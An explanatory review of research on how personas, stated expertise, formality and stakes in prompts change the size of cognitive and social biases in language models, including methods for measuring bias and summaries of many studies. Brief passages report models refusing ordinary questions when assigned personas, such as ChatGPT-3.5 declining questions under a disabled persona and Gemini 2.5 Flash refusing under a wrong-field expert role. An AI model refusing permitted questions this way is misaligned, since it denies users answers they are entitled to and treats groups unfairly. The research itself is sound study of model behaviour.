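# How the persona, stated expertise, formality and stakes of a prompt change the size of biases in language models

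## What does it mean for a prompt to change the size of a bias?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text in response to a written input called a prompt. Their answers often change with details that are irrelevant to the question, such as an unrelated number or the name at the top of a CV. When these changes are consistently in one direction, researchers call this bias. They usually measure it with a short, bare question, which is not how most people write to a chatbot. A user may give the model a role, mention a profession, write casually or formally, or explain what depends on the answer. Any of these might increase, reduce or reverse a bias, so a bias score from a bare test may poorly predict how a model behaves in use.

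### How a prompt reaches a model

A user's message is usually only part of what the model receives. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) describe how the company that develops the model writes some instructions, a business that builds a product on the model adds its own, and the user's message comes last. These earlier instructions make up the system prompt, which users normally cannot see. In their example, the system prompt contains a request for healthy recipes, so when the user asks what to cook, the model suggests something healthy.

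Model developers intend the upper layers to take precedence when instructions conflict. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users by authority. It also notes that the assistant can rely only on what it can observe in the current interaction. Context can therefore strongly affect the response, since a phrase like "I am a nurse" may be the only information the model has about who is asking.

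Putting information in the system prompt rather than the user's message can change the size of a bias. Neumann and colleagues told six commercial models which demographic group the user belonged to, sometimes in the system prompt and sometimes in the user's message, and asked for descriptions of various groups. In all six models, the descriptions showed more bias, judged by their sentiment, when the information was in the system prompt. Two studies that use the same sentence about a user may therefore measure different amounts of bias if they put it in different places.

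### Cognitive bias, social bias and sycophancy

A cognitive bias is a systematic error of judgement of the kind psychologists have long documented in people. The most familiar is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences a judgement. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a reader who learns that 130,000 people travelled on Florida's interstates last year and must then guess how many people live in Florida. A guess in the hundreds of thousands is anchored to the number of travellers, since the population exceeds 20 million. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) reports mostly positive anchoring effects in six open-source language models, with large differences between them.

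Social bias is a difference in how a model treats or describes people because of traits such as race or gender. For example, a model shows social bias if it is given two CVs that are identical except for the name and recommends one for interview more often.

Sycophancy means agreeing with a user's view because the user holds it. *SyPS* (Huang, Fu and Ren, 2026) draws part of its test from the online forum "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a quarrel and ask who was at fault. It uses posts in which the community blamed the writer, and counts a model as sycophantic if it clears the writer. A single such verdict is weak evidence of sycophancy, because the model might have misjudged the quarrel. A verdict that changes when the writer asks for reassurance is stronger evidence, so Huang and colleagues run every post in eight versions, one of them neutral.

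### Bias size and the context effect

Measuring any of these biases takes matched prompts: two prompts identical except for one detail that ought not to affect the answer. *CogBias* (2026) builds every test item this way, with one version that contains a trigger, such as an irrelevant anchor, and a control version that does not. If A and B are the model's answers to the two prompts, or its average answers over many runs, the bias size is the gap between them:

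bias size = A − B

A change in a model's answer is a bias only if the answer ought not to depend on what changed in the prompt. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) presents the same pair of high and low numbers both as the output of an unrelated random-number generator and as figures from a reliable reference source. An estimate that follows the random number is in error. Following the reliable source may be sensible, so a gap between the answers given after its high and low figures is not evidence of bias.

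To find out whether a context changes a bias, a researcher measures the gap twice, in the new context and in a neutral condition without it, and subtracts:

context effect on bias = (A − B in the new context) − (A − B in the neutral condition)

An invented example shows how this works. A researcher asks a model to estimate an accountant's yearly salary, in dollars, from a short job description. Just before the question, the prompt mentions a number from a random-number generator: 40,000 in one version and 90,000 in the other. The researcher runs both versions as they stand, then runs them again with the opening sentence "You are an experienced pay analyst." Suppose the model gives these estimates:

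| Invented figures | After the low number | After the high number | Bias size (high − low) | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona (neutral condition) | 52,000 | 68,000 | 16,000 | 60,000 |
| Expert persona | 66,000 | 72,000 | 6,000 | 69,000 |
| Change | +14,000 | +4,000 | −10,000 | +9,000 |

The context effect is 6,000 − 16,000, or −10,000, so the persona reduced the random number's effect by more than half. The columns give the same result. The persona raised the estimate after the high number by 4,000 and the estimate after the low number by 14,000, and 4,000 − 14,000 is also −10,000. Epidemiologists call this quantity an interaction contrast and use it to check whether two risk factors do more harm together than their separate effects would suggest; *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection* gives the formula. The column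 calculation shows that a context changes the size of a bias only if it moves the two matched answers by different amounts. If the persona had added 9,000 to both estimates, the bias would still have been 16,000.

The size of a bias is also separate from accuracy. If the accountant really earns 60,000, both estimates without the persona miss by 8,000. With the persona they miss by 6,000 and 12,000, or 9,000 on average, so the persona has made the model less biased but slightly less accurate. If the accountant earns 70,000 instead, the average miss drops from 10,000 to 3,000, and the persona has reduced bias and improved accuracy. The true salary does not affect the size of the bias because it is not part of the formula. An experiment showing that an expert persona raises or lowers a model's test scores therefore does not show whether its biases grew or shrank. Knipper and colleagues measure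 bias separately from accuracy by classing each answer as biased, unbiased or unrelated, whether or not it is correct. Huang and colleagues make a similar distinction for tone, accepting that a model may reasonably sound warmer to a distressed user provided that its verdict on the quarrel does not change.

### How one result can look like a rise or a fall

Many bias tests record percentages, such as the share of CVs a model recommends. One change in a percentage can be larger in percentage points while another is larger in relative terms, and both comparisons are correct. Rohrer and Arslan show this in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, using simulated data on a mentoring programme meant to stop employees from quitting. Mentoring cut the quitting rate from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote workers and from 46.0% to 32.1% among on-site workers. The effect was much larger for on-site workers in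 percentage points (13.9 against 3.4), but much larger for remote workers in relative terms (a 76% reduction against 30%).

The same thing can happen with a context effect. In another invented case, a model in the neutral condition recommends 40% of CVs under one name and 30% of identical CVs under another. When the prompt gives it the role of a very strict recruiter, it recommends 8% and 4%. The gap falls from 10 percentage points to 4, but the ratio between the rates rises from 1.33 to 2. Researchers could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same data about whether the role reduced or increased bias, depending on which measure they used.

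Part of the problem is a floor effect. When a model recommends hardly anyone, the rates are close to zero and have little room to differ. If the higher rate is 8%, the gap cannot exceed 8 points. A ceiling effect occurs when a lenient role pushes both rates to nearly 100%. In both cases, a smaller gap may reflect how strict the model has become more than how evenly it treats people. Some researchers therefore use log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of one answer's probability to the other's, which has no floor or ceiling. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of changing a single persona attribute this way. On that scale, the strict recruiter's bias rises from about 0.44 to 0.74.

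No scale is right for every purpose. Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 2*, advises researchers to choose and state their scale before they estimate anything, and recommends plain differences for most policy questions because they relate directly to outcomes. For every 1,000 applicants with each name, the disfavoured group gets 40 fewer recommendations with the strict recruiter, compared with 100 fewer in the neutral condition. But with the strict recruiter, an applicant with the disfavoured name has half the chance of an equally qualified rival. Rohrer and Arslan suggest reporting results on several scales where more than one is defensible, which seems the safest course here. A reversal, where the model favours one name in the neutral condition and the other in the new context, appears on any sensible scale. A study can still miss it by comparing only the magnitudes of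 the gaps, since +10 points and −10 points then count as equal.

### Why the neutral condition needs controls of its own

Adding a persona makes a prompt longer, and the extra text can itself change the size of a bias. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs, 2026) tested for this by measuring nine cognitive biases in eight models from 2024. It used matched prompts in three conditions: with no earlier message from the user, after a neutral message, and after a message that itself showed a human bias. For the small model Llama-3.1-8B, the average size of the bias, on a scale where 1 is the maximum, was 0.350 with no message, 0.436 after the neutral message and 0.401 after the biased one. The biased message therefore raised the model's bias by 0.051 compared with no message, but lowered it by 0.035 compared with the neutral message. The neutral message raised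 the score in seven of the eight models and lowered it in Claude-3.5-Haiku. A persona study that uses only a bare prompt for comparison likewise risks attributing to the persona an effect that any added text would have had.

The measured size of a bias can also depend on how the question is worded. In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whether they agreed with 200 stereotype statements, wording the question in five equivalent ways. For 17.1% of the pairs of model and statement, the answer depended on the wording. Some of this variation is noise, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. On a smaller set, answers changed in 10.5% of cases across three wordings and in 6.3% across three identical prompts, so the wording itself accounts for roughly four points. The share of stereotypes a model endorsed varied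 by 5 to 14 percentage points across wordings. A gap between matched prompts may be more stable than this share, since rewording can shift the answers to both prompts in the same way, but researchers have to check this.

A paraphrase control tests whether a change in bias could come from wording alone. The researcher writes the neutral prompt in several equivalent ways, measures the bias for each, and checks whether the bias under the persona falls outside that range. In the salary example, the expert persona reduced the gap to 6,000. If five paraphrases of the neutral prompt gave gaps between 13,000 and 19,000, the persona probably had an effect. If they gave gaps between 5,000 and 20,000, the reduction could be due to phrasing.

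*Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) reports this kind of comparison for models that play participants in behavioural studies. It scores the simulation rather than measuring a bias, but the same reasoning applies. Rewriting the role (from "You are participating" to "Imagine you are a person"), layout and instructions moved the score by up to 13.3 percentage points. Switching between four designs for the simulated participant moved it more in every combination of model and study tested, so the design effects passed the check. Many plausible persona effects would be smaller than 13.3 points and would fail it.

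### Role, user, register and stakes

Four features of a prompt might change the size of a bias, and they are easy to confuse. An assigned persona is a role the prompt gives to the model, as in "You are an experienced pay analyst." Stated expertise belongs to someone else, either the user ("I am a pay analyst") or a person whose opinion the prompt quotes ("A pay analyst told me it should be 90,000"). Neumann and colleagues make the same distinction with "You are a concerned mother" and "The user is a concerned mother". A role sets the voice the model should adopt, whereas a description of the user may lead the model to adjust its answer to the user or to defer.

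Register is how formal or casual the prompt is, in its wording or in the setting it implies. "Whats a decent wage for an accountant" is a casual request, and "Please provide an estimate of the annual salary for the following position" is a formal request for the same information. Stakes are the consequences of the answer, as described in the prompt, and the people they affect. For example, the estimate might settle a bet between friends or determine what a company offers a new employee.

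In ordinary messages, these features occur together. A doctor who writes "I need the dose for a patient tonight" indicates both expertise and high stakes, probably in a professional register. If a model's bias changes in response, only an experiment that varies one feature at a time can show which one caused the change.

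## Does telling a model to act as an expert or a novice change its errors of judgement?

Guides to writing prompts often recommend giving the model an expert role. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) cites such advice from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, including the sample prompt "You are a world-class Python developer." In the most direct test on cognitive biases, an expert-like role made answers more rational and a lay role made some of them less rational, but neither effect was much larger than four percentage points. The expert-like role also named the rule that the researchers used to mark many of the answers, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from expertise.

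### A rational investor and a retail investor

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models from the ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families sixteen questions that psychologists had used to demonstrate biases in people. Six questions concern preferences, such as how someone weighs losses against gains, or money now against money later. The other ten concern errors of belief, such as anchoring, overconfidence and the gambler's fallacy (expecting tails because the last few tosses came up heads). Each model answered each question 100 times.

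One of the preference questions has two scenarios. In the first, you have received $1,000 and must choose between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000 or nothing. In the second, you have received $2,000 and must choose between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Both scenarios offer the same choice between ending up with $1,500 for certain and an even chance of ending up with $1,000 or $2,000. Most people nevertheless take the certain option in the first and gamble in the second. Bini and colleagues class that pattern as "human-like", the certain option in both scenarios as "rational", and any other combination as "other". With no role in the prompt, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave the human-like pattern all 100 times, while Llama 3 70B gave the rational one all 100 times.

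For preference questions, the standard of rationality is expected utility theory, in which a decision-maker multiplies the value they place on each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option and picks the highest total. For belief questions, the standard is correct reasoning about probability and evidence. The largest models did much better on beliefs than on preferences. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten belief questions but mostly human-like answers to five of the six preference questions. Assigning this model a role could therefore improve its preference answers far more than its belief answers, which were already mostly rational.

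To test the effect of a role, the researchers added one sentence to the start of the prompt. One version gave the model the role of a "rational investor" and told it to use expected utility to make its decisions. The other asked it to think of itself as a "real-world retail investor", meaning a member of the public who invests their own money. The table gives the average changes across the twelve models.

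| Change from the prompt with no role, in percentage points | Rational investor | Retail investor |
|---|---|---|
| Preference questions: rational answers | +4.3 | −3.9 |
| Preference questions: human-like answers | −4.1 (weak evidence) | +1.5 (not significant) |
| Belief questions: rational answers | +3.3 (weak evidence) | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Belief questions: human-like answers | −0.7 (not significant) | +0.8 (not significant) |

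"Weak evidence" here means significant only at the 10% level; the two results without a label are significant at the 5% level.

The rows on human-like answers come closest to measuring bias, and the roles' effects appear weaker there. On preference questions, the rational investor role lowered human-like answers by about as much as it raised rational ones. On belief questions, it raised rational answers by 3.3 points but lowered human-like ones by only 0.7 points, so most of the gain came from answers that had been wrong in some other way. The retail investor role lowered rational answers on preference questions by 3.9 points, but more than half of these became "other" answers, so the role made the models less rational without clearly making them more prone to the usual human errors.

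Bini and colleagues call the effect "economically modest", since human-like answers often made up more than half the total on preference questions before they added a role. The 4.3-point average could come from a few large changes. Twelve models and six questions make 72 combinations, and in many of them the model gave the same type of answer every time. If three of the 72 switched completely from irrational to rational and the rest stayed the same, the average would rise by about four points. The significance tests treat answers to the same question as related, which is sensible but leaves only six independent groups for preferences. Tests with so few groups tend to overstate how certain the results are.

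Adding any sentence to the prompt might have changed the answers, as neutral messages did in the experiment by Weerasekara and colleagues. Bini and colleagues compared their roles only with a prompt that had no role, so they cannot rule this out for either role alone. However, the two role sentences are similar in form and had opposite effects on preference questions. If added text in general had caused the changes, both sentences would more likely have moved the answers in the same direction.

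### Did the role make the models reason more carefully?

Along with each choice, the models had to report their confidence, from 0 to 1, and whether their reasoning was more intuitive or more analytical. Bini and colleagues used these reports in a mediation analysis, a statistical test of whether a treatment works through an intermediate step. They ran it on the preference questions in three stages.

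They first checked whether the roles changed the reported confidence and reasoning. The rational investor role raised the share of answers with confidence above 0.9 by 6.6 percentage points, and the share with reasoning labelled analytical by 11.4 points. The retail investor role lowered them by 6.0 and 8.0 points. Next, they checked whether these reports correlated with the answers. In the rational investor data, answers labelled analytical were about 40 points more likely to be rational, and high-confidence answers were about 35 points less likely to be human-like. Finally, they added both reports to the regression estimating each role's effect. If the roles worked through confidence and reasoning, little of their effect should then remain. The rational investor effect fell from 4.3 points to less than 0.1, and the retail investor effect shrank from −3.9 points to −0.5.

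If a role makes 11.4% more of the answers analytical, and analytical answers are 40 percentage points more likely to be rational, the expected gain in rational answers is about 4.6 points, which is close to the role's whole effect.

But this does not show that the role improved the model's answers by improving its reasoning. In the paper's sample prompt, the answer template puts the choice first, then the confidence, a short explanation and finally the type of reasoning. Language models produce text in order, so the label cannot have caused the choice that comes before it. The label may reflect how the model made the choice, or the model may have picked it to suit its role, since a rational investor who uses expected utility would presumably claim to be analytical. The researchers also controlled which role a model received, but not its confidence or reasoning. A question that invites calculation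 might produce both more analytical labels and more rational answers, whatever the role.

A stronger test would change the amount of reasoning directly. In *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for a different bias, the tendency of models that simulate survey respondents to give kinder and more socially approved answers than real respondents do. They used three models with a thinking mode, which lets the model work through a problem before answering. Switching it on reduced the bias in all three, though some bias remained in most categories of question. More reasoning can therefore reduce at least one bias, but this doesn't show that an expert role makes a model reason more, and self-reported labels are weak evidence that it does.

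### Longer instructions did not help

A short role seems to help a little, and a fuller explanation of rational choice might help more. Bini and colleagues tried two longer prompts on three of the preference questions, which covered gains and losses and small probabilities. On these questions, the rational investor sentence alone raised the share of rational answers by 4.0 points.

The first longer prompt added a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility: list the possible levels of wealth, judge the value of each, weight it by its probability and add up the results. Rational answers were 9.9 points less common than with the role alone, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no change. The second prompt added a summary of the biases that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described in their 1979 paper on decisions under risk, and told the model to avoid them. Rational answers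 fell by 28.7 points compared with the role alone. Human-like answers rose by 20.4 points, but the evidence for that rise was weak.

The summary did about seven times as much harm as the short role had done good, so adding detail to an expert role does not always make it more effective. The researchers suggest that too much information impaired the model's judgement. The detailed description of how people get such choices wrong may instead have made those wrong answers more likely. Testing a summary of the same length on an unrelated topic would have helped to separate these explanations, but the experiment did not include one.

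### A role that contains the marking scheme

The rational investor sentence gives the model an identity and also names expected utility, which is the standard for marking the preference questions. The model may therefore score higher without having any better judgement. Bini and colleagues did not test either part of the sentence alone. To find out which part mattered, a researcher could compare "use the expected utility framework", with no role, and "you are an experienced investor", with no rule.

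The other results give mixed hints about whether naming the rule helped. If it did, explaining the rule step by step should have helped at least as much, but it did not. The role also made rational answers more common on belief questions, where expected utility gives little direct guidance. But that was the weaker of the two gains, and the role barely reduced human-like errors on those questions.

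The retail investor role contains no such rule, so it is a cleaner test in that respect, but its results are ambiguous for a different reason. A model playing a "real-world" investor may try to reproduce what such investors do, including their mistakes. Its less rational answers would then be accurate imitation, and would reveal little about how well the model judges when it aims for the correct answer.

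The age of the models also limits what we can conclude from the experiment. All twelve came out between 2022 and 2024, well before the models people use at the end of 2026. Bini and colleagues found that newer and larger models gave more human-like answers on preferences and more rational ones on beliefs. If those trends continued, there would now be more bias for a role to correct on preferences and even less on beliefs, but we can't infer from this whether a role would correct it.

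### What expert and novice roles do to accuracy

Researchers have studied the effect of expertise on accuracy much more closely than its effect on bias. An early study, *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases* (Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues, 2023), began its prompts with phrases such as "If you were a 4-year-old". In a game where the model had to choose repeatedly between two options with unknown payoffs, Vicuna-13B, a small model of the time, earned more as the persona's age rose from 2 to 20. With older personas, the model also explored less and more often chose the option that had paid best. On multiple-choice exam questions, personas with expertise in the subject scored higher than those with expertise in an unrelated field.

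These results helped to popularise the idea that giving a model a role can bring out or suppress its abilities. However, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, point out that the study had no condition without a persona, so it could not show whether the right expert improved the answers or the wrong expert made them worse.

Basil and colleagues gave six models, among them GPT-4o, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, difficult questions in science, engineering and law, and ran each question 25 times under each prompt. On 198 PhD-level science questions, no expert persona reliably improved on the prompt without one. On a second set of 300 questions, expert personas gave no significant improvement in five of the six models and sometimes reduced accuracy. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, where an engineering expert persona, for example, added 8.9 percentage points.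 Expert personas may have helped little partly because the comparison prompt already called the model "a very intelligent assistant".

Low-knowledge personas were more likely to change accuracy. On the science questions, o4-mini did worse as a layperson, a young child and a toddler. But some of these descriptions come close to telling the model to make mistakes, since the child "sometimes mixes things up" and the toddler believes the moon is made of cheese. The layperson, who simply has "no special training", is the fairest test of a novice role. It reduced accuracy for o4-mini on the science questions and for Gemini 2.0 Flash on the second set. However, the young child persona raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on the science questions by 9.8 points. When told to act as an expert in the wrong field, the same model refused to answer in more than 10 of the 25 attempts at a question, on average.

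Luz de Araujo and colleagues looked for smaller effects in nine open-weight models on 27 tasks. They arranged personas in levels, for example from no education to a graduate degree, or from "an expert in math" to an expert in one narrow branch of it. Greater expertise had a real but very small benefit. On average, each additional level of education raised accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, each level of specialisation by 0.8, and each step closer to the subject of the question by 0.2.

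They also tried personas that should make no difference, such as "Your name is Alexander" or "Your favorite color is red". In the worst cases, these reduced accuracy by almost 30 percentage points. That figure is the gap between using no persona and using the worst name or colour in a group, so it should not be compared directly with the average gains from expertise. Significant effects appeared in 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model and on whether the detail was a name or a colour, and most were harmful. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant details helped only the largest ones.

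These results measure accuracy rather than bias, which need not change when accuracy does. But they make it unlikely that an expert role gives a model a large general boost in competence, which might have carried over to its judgement. They also show that a study of expertise needs a control with an irrelevant persona as well as one with no persona. If "You are an investor called Alexander" reduced a bias as much as "You are an expert investor", the expertise would not explain the reduction.

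### Professional roles come with aims

Real professions differ in what they look for as well as in how much they know. *The Analyst in the Prompt* (Asaad, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this can matter. The researchers gave twelve models extracts from 3,575 annual and quarterly reports by large American companies. For each report, the model returned a personalised score and an evidence score, both from −1 (very negative about the company) to +1 (very positive). The researchers told the models that the evidence score must not depend on any role, so any shift the role causes in that score counts as bias.

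The comparison role was "a careful financial analyst". One alternative was an "everyday retail investor with no specialist training", told to read the report as a careful non-expert would. These roles differ almost only in expertise, because both are careful and neither has a reason to favour good or bad news. Switching to the lay role made little difference. Across the twelve models, it changed the average evidence score by between −0.11 and +0.03, and the typical change, ignoring direction, was about 0.04.

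Other professional roles shifted the score much more. A short-seller makes money when a share price falls, and the prompt for this role told the model to look for hidden problems. The role shifted the score by about 0.30 on average, always downwards where it had any effect, and by as much as 0.74 in Llama 3.1 8B. It had a larger effect than the lay role in eleven of the twelve models. The role of credit analyst, someone who judges whether a company can repay its debts, raised the score in eleven models, by 0.14 on average. The focus of a role mattered far more than its level of expertise, since these two specialist roles moved the score in opposite directions on the same evidence.

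A system that searches a long report on behalf of a short-seller may select gloomier passages, which would make a lower score reasonable. To test whether this explained the shifts, the researchers then gave every role identical passages. Across four of the roles with the strongest effects, an average of 69% of the shift remained, so most of it came from how the models interpreted the evidence.

Another version of the experiment put the outlook in a description of the user instead of in the model's role. The model was again told to act as a neutral analyst, but for a user who worried about large losses. This reduced the short-seller effect by 51% to 87%, depending on the model. The wording changed along with the position, so the reduction may not be due to the position alone. No version described the user as a retail investor, so the experiment doesn't show whether describing a lay user changes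 a model's judgement less than giving the model a lay role.

The lay role does not appear to have made the models worse at reading the reports. Companies that the models scored highest under this role outperformed those they scored lowest by 2.65 percentage points over the following year, compared with an average of 2.96 points across all nine alternative roles. Asaad and colleagues warn that the models may have seen some of these reports in training, so the figures are better for comparing roles than for judging how well models can forecast.

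### Careful characters are not reliably less biased

An expert role might also affect a model's biases by implying a careful character. In *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation*, He and Liu (2025) gave four models personas based on the five broad traits that psychologists use to describe personality, and measured eight cognitive biases with and without the personas. In their test of anchoring, for example, the model saw that a university had admitted or rejected one student, then decided whether to admit another. They measured the bias as the effect of the first decision on the second student's admission rate.

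Conscientiousness, which covers being organised and responsible, is the trait that most resembles professional care. The table shows the size of each bias without a persona and with a conscientious one. It leaves out two biases that barely appeared in any of the models. A negative number means the bias ran opposite to the usual human direction.

| Bias | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B |
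|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 0.112 → 0.101 | 0.008 → 0.011 | −0.243 → −0.202 | 0.059 → 0.371 |
| Framing (asking whether to admit or to reject) | −0.063 → −0.002 | −0.013 → 0.005 | −0.052 → −0.080 | 0.022 → 0.019 |
| Decoy effect (a worse third option makes another look better) | 0.036 → 0.228 | −0.385 → −0.201 | 0.128 → 0.075 | 0.103 → 0.046 |
| Risk aversion (choices change between gains and losses) | 0.044 → 0.166 | 0.544 → 0.353 | 0.428 → 0.000 | 0.074 → 0.000 |
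| Status quo bias | 0.134 → 0.189 | −0.101 → 0.053 | −0.320 → −0.257 | −0.004 → 0.280 |
| Endowment effect (valuing a thing more because you own it) | 4% → 56% | 23% → 29% | 91% → 61% | 40% → 68% |

The bias moved closer to zero in 14 of these 24 cases and further from it in 10. The results depended heavily on the model. The conscientious persona reduced five of the six biases in Llama 3 70B but increased four of the six in GPT-4o. Some other traits produced larger changes. A neurotic persona raised anchoring in Llama 3 8B from 0.059 to 0.840, so that the decision about the second student depended largely on the decision about the first.

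He and Liu also reversed each trait. A conscientious persona and its opposite often pushed a bias in the same direction. Both reduced anchoring in Llama 3 70B, and both increased the decoy effect in GPT-4o. This suggests that part of the effect came from having any persona at all, as with the irrelevant names and colours that changed accuracy. A general effect of personas would not easily explain why the two investor roles had opposite effects.

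### Playing a person and predicting a person

Researchers can also keep the character the same but change how the prompt presents it, either telling the model "You are a retail investor" or asking what a retail investor would choose. Li and colleagues compared these approaches in their work on kinder and more socially approved answers. They ordered the options in each survey question from least to most benevolent and compared the model's average position with that of real respondents. Across all their models and types of question, the average gap was 0.027. On a question with four options, that is roughly equivalent to moving one answer in ten up by one option.

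Three models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1-mini, answered the same questions as themselves, in the role of a specific person, and by predicting what that person would choose. In every model, the bias was largest in direct answers, smaller in role-play and smallest in predictions, but it never disappeared or changed direction. The researchers suggest that predicting someone else's choice produces a more detached answer than speaking as that person.

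The study did not vary expertise, and it measured bias as the gap between models and people rather than between matched prompts. But it shows that two experiments with the same character could find biases of different sizes because one used the first person and the other the third.

It also found a limit on the roles models can play. When the researchers rewrote the personas as antisocial and selfish, the models' answers became less benevolent on some topics. But on questions about helping others, avoiding harm and appearing respectable, their answers never became less benevolent than the average real respondent's. Novice roles might have a similar limit. Bini and colleagues found that a model told to act as an untrained investor made no more errors about probability than before, but it may have failed to play the part.

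### How little is known about expertise itself

Only two of these experiments compare an expert-like role with a lay one on a judgement that should not depend on the role. In the first, rational answers to preference questions were 8.2 points more common with the rational investor role than with the retail investor role, and human-like answers were 5.6 points less common. This comparison is the less clean of the two, because one role named the decision rule. In the second, replacing a careful analyst with a careful non-expert barely changed most models' scores. Expertise alone has therefore not been shown to reduce a cognitive bias by more than a few points, and the same persona can reduce bias in one model and increase it in another.

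A better experiment would use two roles that differ only in knowledge, such as an investor with twenty years' experience and one in their first week. It would leave out any decision rule, give both roles the same aims, word each role in several ways and add an irrelevant persona as a control. It would also report each bias and each model separately, since large effects in opposite directions could average out to nearly zero.

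## Do assigned personas change social and political bias?

A persona can bring social bias into a model's answers in two ways. The model may play the persona as a stereotype, for example by declining a physics question because the persona is religious. It may also treat other people unfairly while playing the persona, for example by preferring architects from one continent when told to be an architect. Both have appeared in experiments, and the effects were largest when the prompt itself suggested a stereotype.

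Stereotyped portrayal and unfair treatment need different measurements, but several well-known studies mix the two. Researchers test for stereotyped portrayal by giving the same question to two personas, such as a Christian and an atheist, and comparing the answers. They test for unfair treatment by measuring the model's bias towards other people with and without the persona.

### Large drops in 2023, mostly noise in 2025

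Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Runs Deep*, gave four models 19 personas defined by race, gender, religion, disability or politics, and tested them on 24 datasets covering subjects from maths to law. The June 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5 scored 33% lower on average, in relative terms, with the persona of a physically disabled person than with that of an able-bodied person. The gap was significant in 23 of the 24 datasets. Yet when the researchers asked the same model directly, it answered that disability does not affect mathematical ability.

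Many of the errors were refusals. They made up 58% of the disabled persona's errors, and the model often gave the disability as its reason. But refusals do not explain all the gaps between personas. On college maths questions that the model answered in both roles, it scored 39% lower as a Donald Trump supporter than as a Barack Obama supporter.

Gupta and colleagues counted a persona as biased if its accuracy fell significantly on at least one dataset. By that measure, 80% of personas showed bias in the June version of ChatGPT-3.5 and in Llama 2, 100% in the November version of ChatGPT-3.5, and 42% in GPT-4-Turbo. They tested each persona on 24 datasets, so some drops could have occurred by chance. The 42% is therefore weaker evidence of bias than the large, consistent gaps in ChatGPT-3.5.

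The wording of the instructions probably contributed to the gaps. One of the three versions told the model to "closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona", which may lead it to guess what a disabled or religious person knows. Results also varied by version, with the disabled persona's average drop at 40% across all three but 53% with one of them. Telling the model to avoid stereotypes made little difference. Adding relevant expertise, as in "a physically disabled historian" for history questions, reduced the gaps considerably, which suggests that they came partly from assumptions about what the persona would know.

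In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) found almost no gaps of this kind. They tested four models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, on 1,800 multiple-choice questions in 18 subjects, using short personas such as "You are a female". Of 720 comparisons between personas, five showed a significant difference in accuracy, a number that chance alone could easily produce. Only two remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

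The newer models may have improved, or the later test may have been milder. The later study varied sex, ethnicity and migrant status, but not disability or religion, where Gupta and colleagues had found the widest gaps. In the earlier study, even ChatGPT-3.5 showed no significant overall drop when assigned the persona of a man, a woman or a Caucasian person. The later prompts also did not ask the model to match the persona's abilities. Each comparison used only 100 questions, too few to detect a gap of a few points reliably.

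Neither study used paraphrases of an ordinary assistant prompt as a control. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2025) gave seven models 162 personas from 12 categories, including gender, sexual orientation and occupation, and tested them on five datasets covering factual questions and questions about beliefs and values. As controls, they used 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant" and a prompt with no persona.

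### When the persona already predicts the decision

Exam questions have correct answers that a persona should not change, but people from different groups sometimes do make different decisions about how to live. *Actions Speak Louder Than Words* (Li, Shirado and Das, 2025) studied four such decisions: whether to evacuate before a possible flood, whether to join a protest against official advice, whether to share a negative article about a political opponent, and whether to train as an astronaut or a plumber.

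A model first wrote 100 characters for each group, such as women or conservatives, giving each a name, a background and a personality. It then made the decision as each character. In GPT-4o, the gap between the groups most and least likely to choose a given option averaged 55 percentage points and was significant in 11 of 12 combinations of trait and decision. For example, 99 of 100 Asian characters stayed away from the protest, while every Black and Native American character joined it.

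GPT-4o seemed far less biased when the researchers described a decision and asked which group the person probably belonged to. It showed a significant bias in only one of the 12 combinations. But the model could answer "unknown" to this question, whereas the characters had to choose, so the difference between the two tests does not measure how much bias the personas added.

To find out what produced the gaps, Li, Shirado and Das removed parts of the method in turn. In one version, the characters had only a name and a group label, such as "female". In another, they had full descriptions, but the model wrote these without being told what decision the character would face. In the flood scenario, GPT-4o showed no significant gap by gender or race in either version. The gaps appeared only when the model was told the decision before it wrote the characters. For characters defined by their politics,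 the pattern was less clear.

The request for those characters explains much of this result. For the flood scenario, the request included how likely the person would be to evacuate and in what circumstances, so the description already contained a prediction of the decision, much as the rational investor role contained the rule for marking its answers. The experiment shows that GPT-4o relies on stereotypes when it predicts behaviour from a single trait. Detailed descriptions without the prediction produced no significant gap by gender or race in the flood scenario, so the experiment does not show that detailed personas generally reveal a bias that short ones hide.

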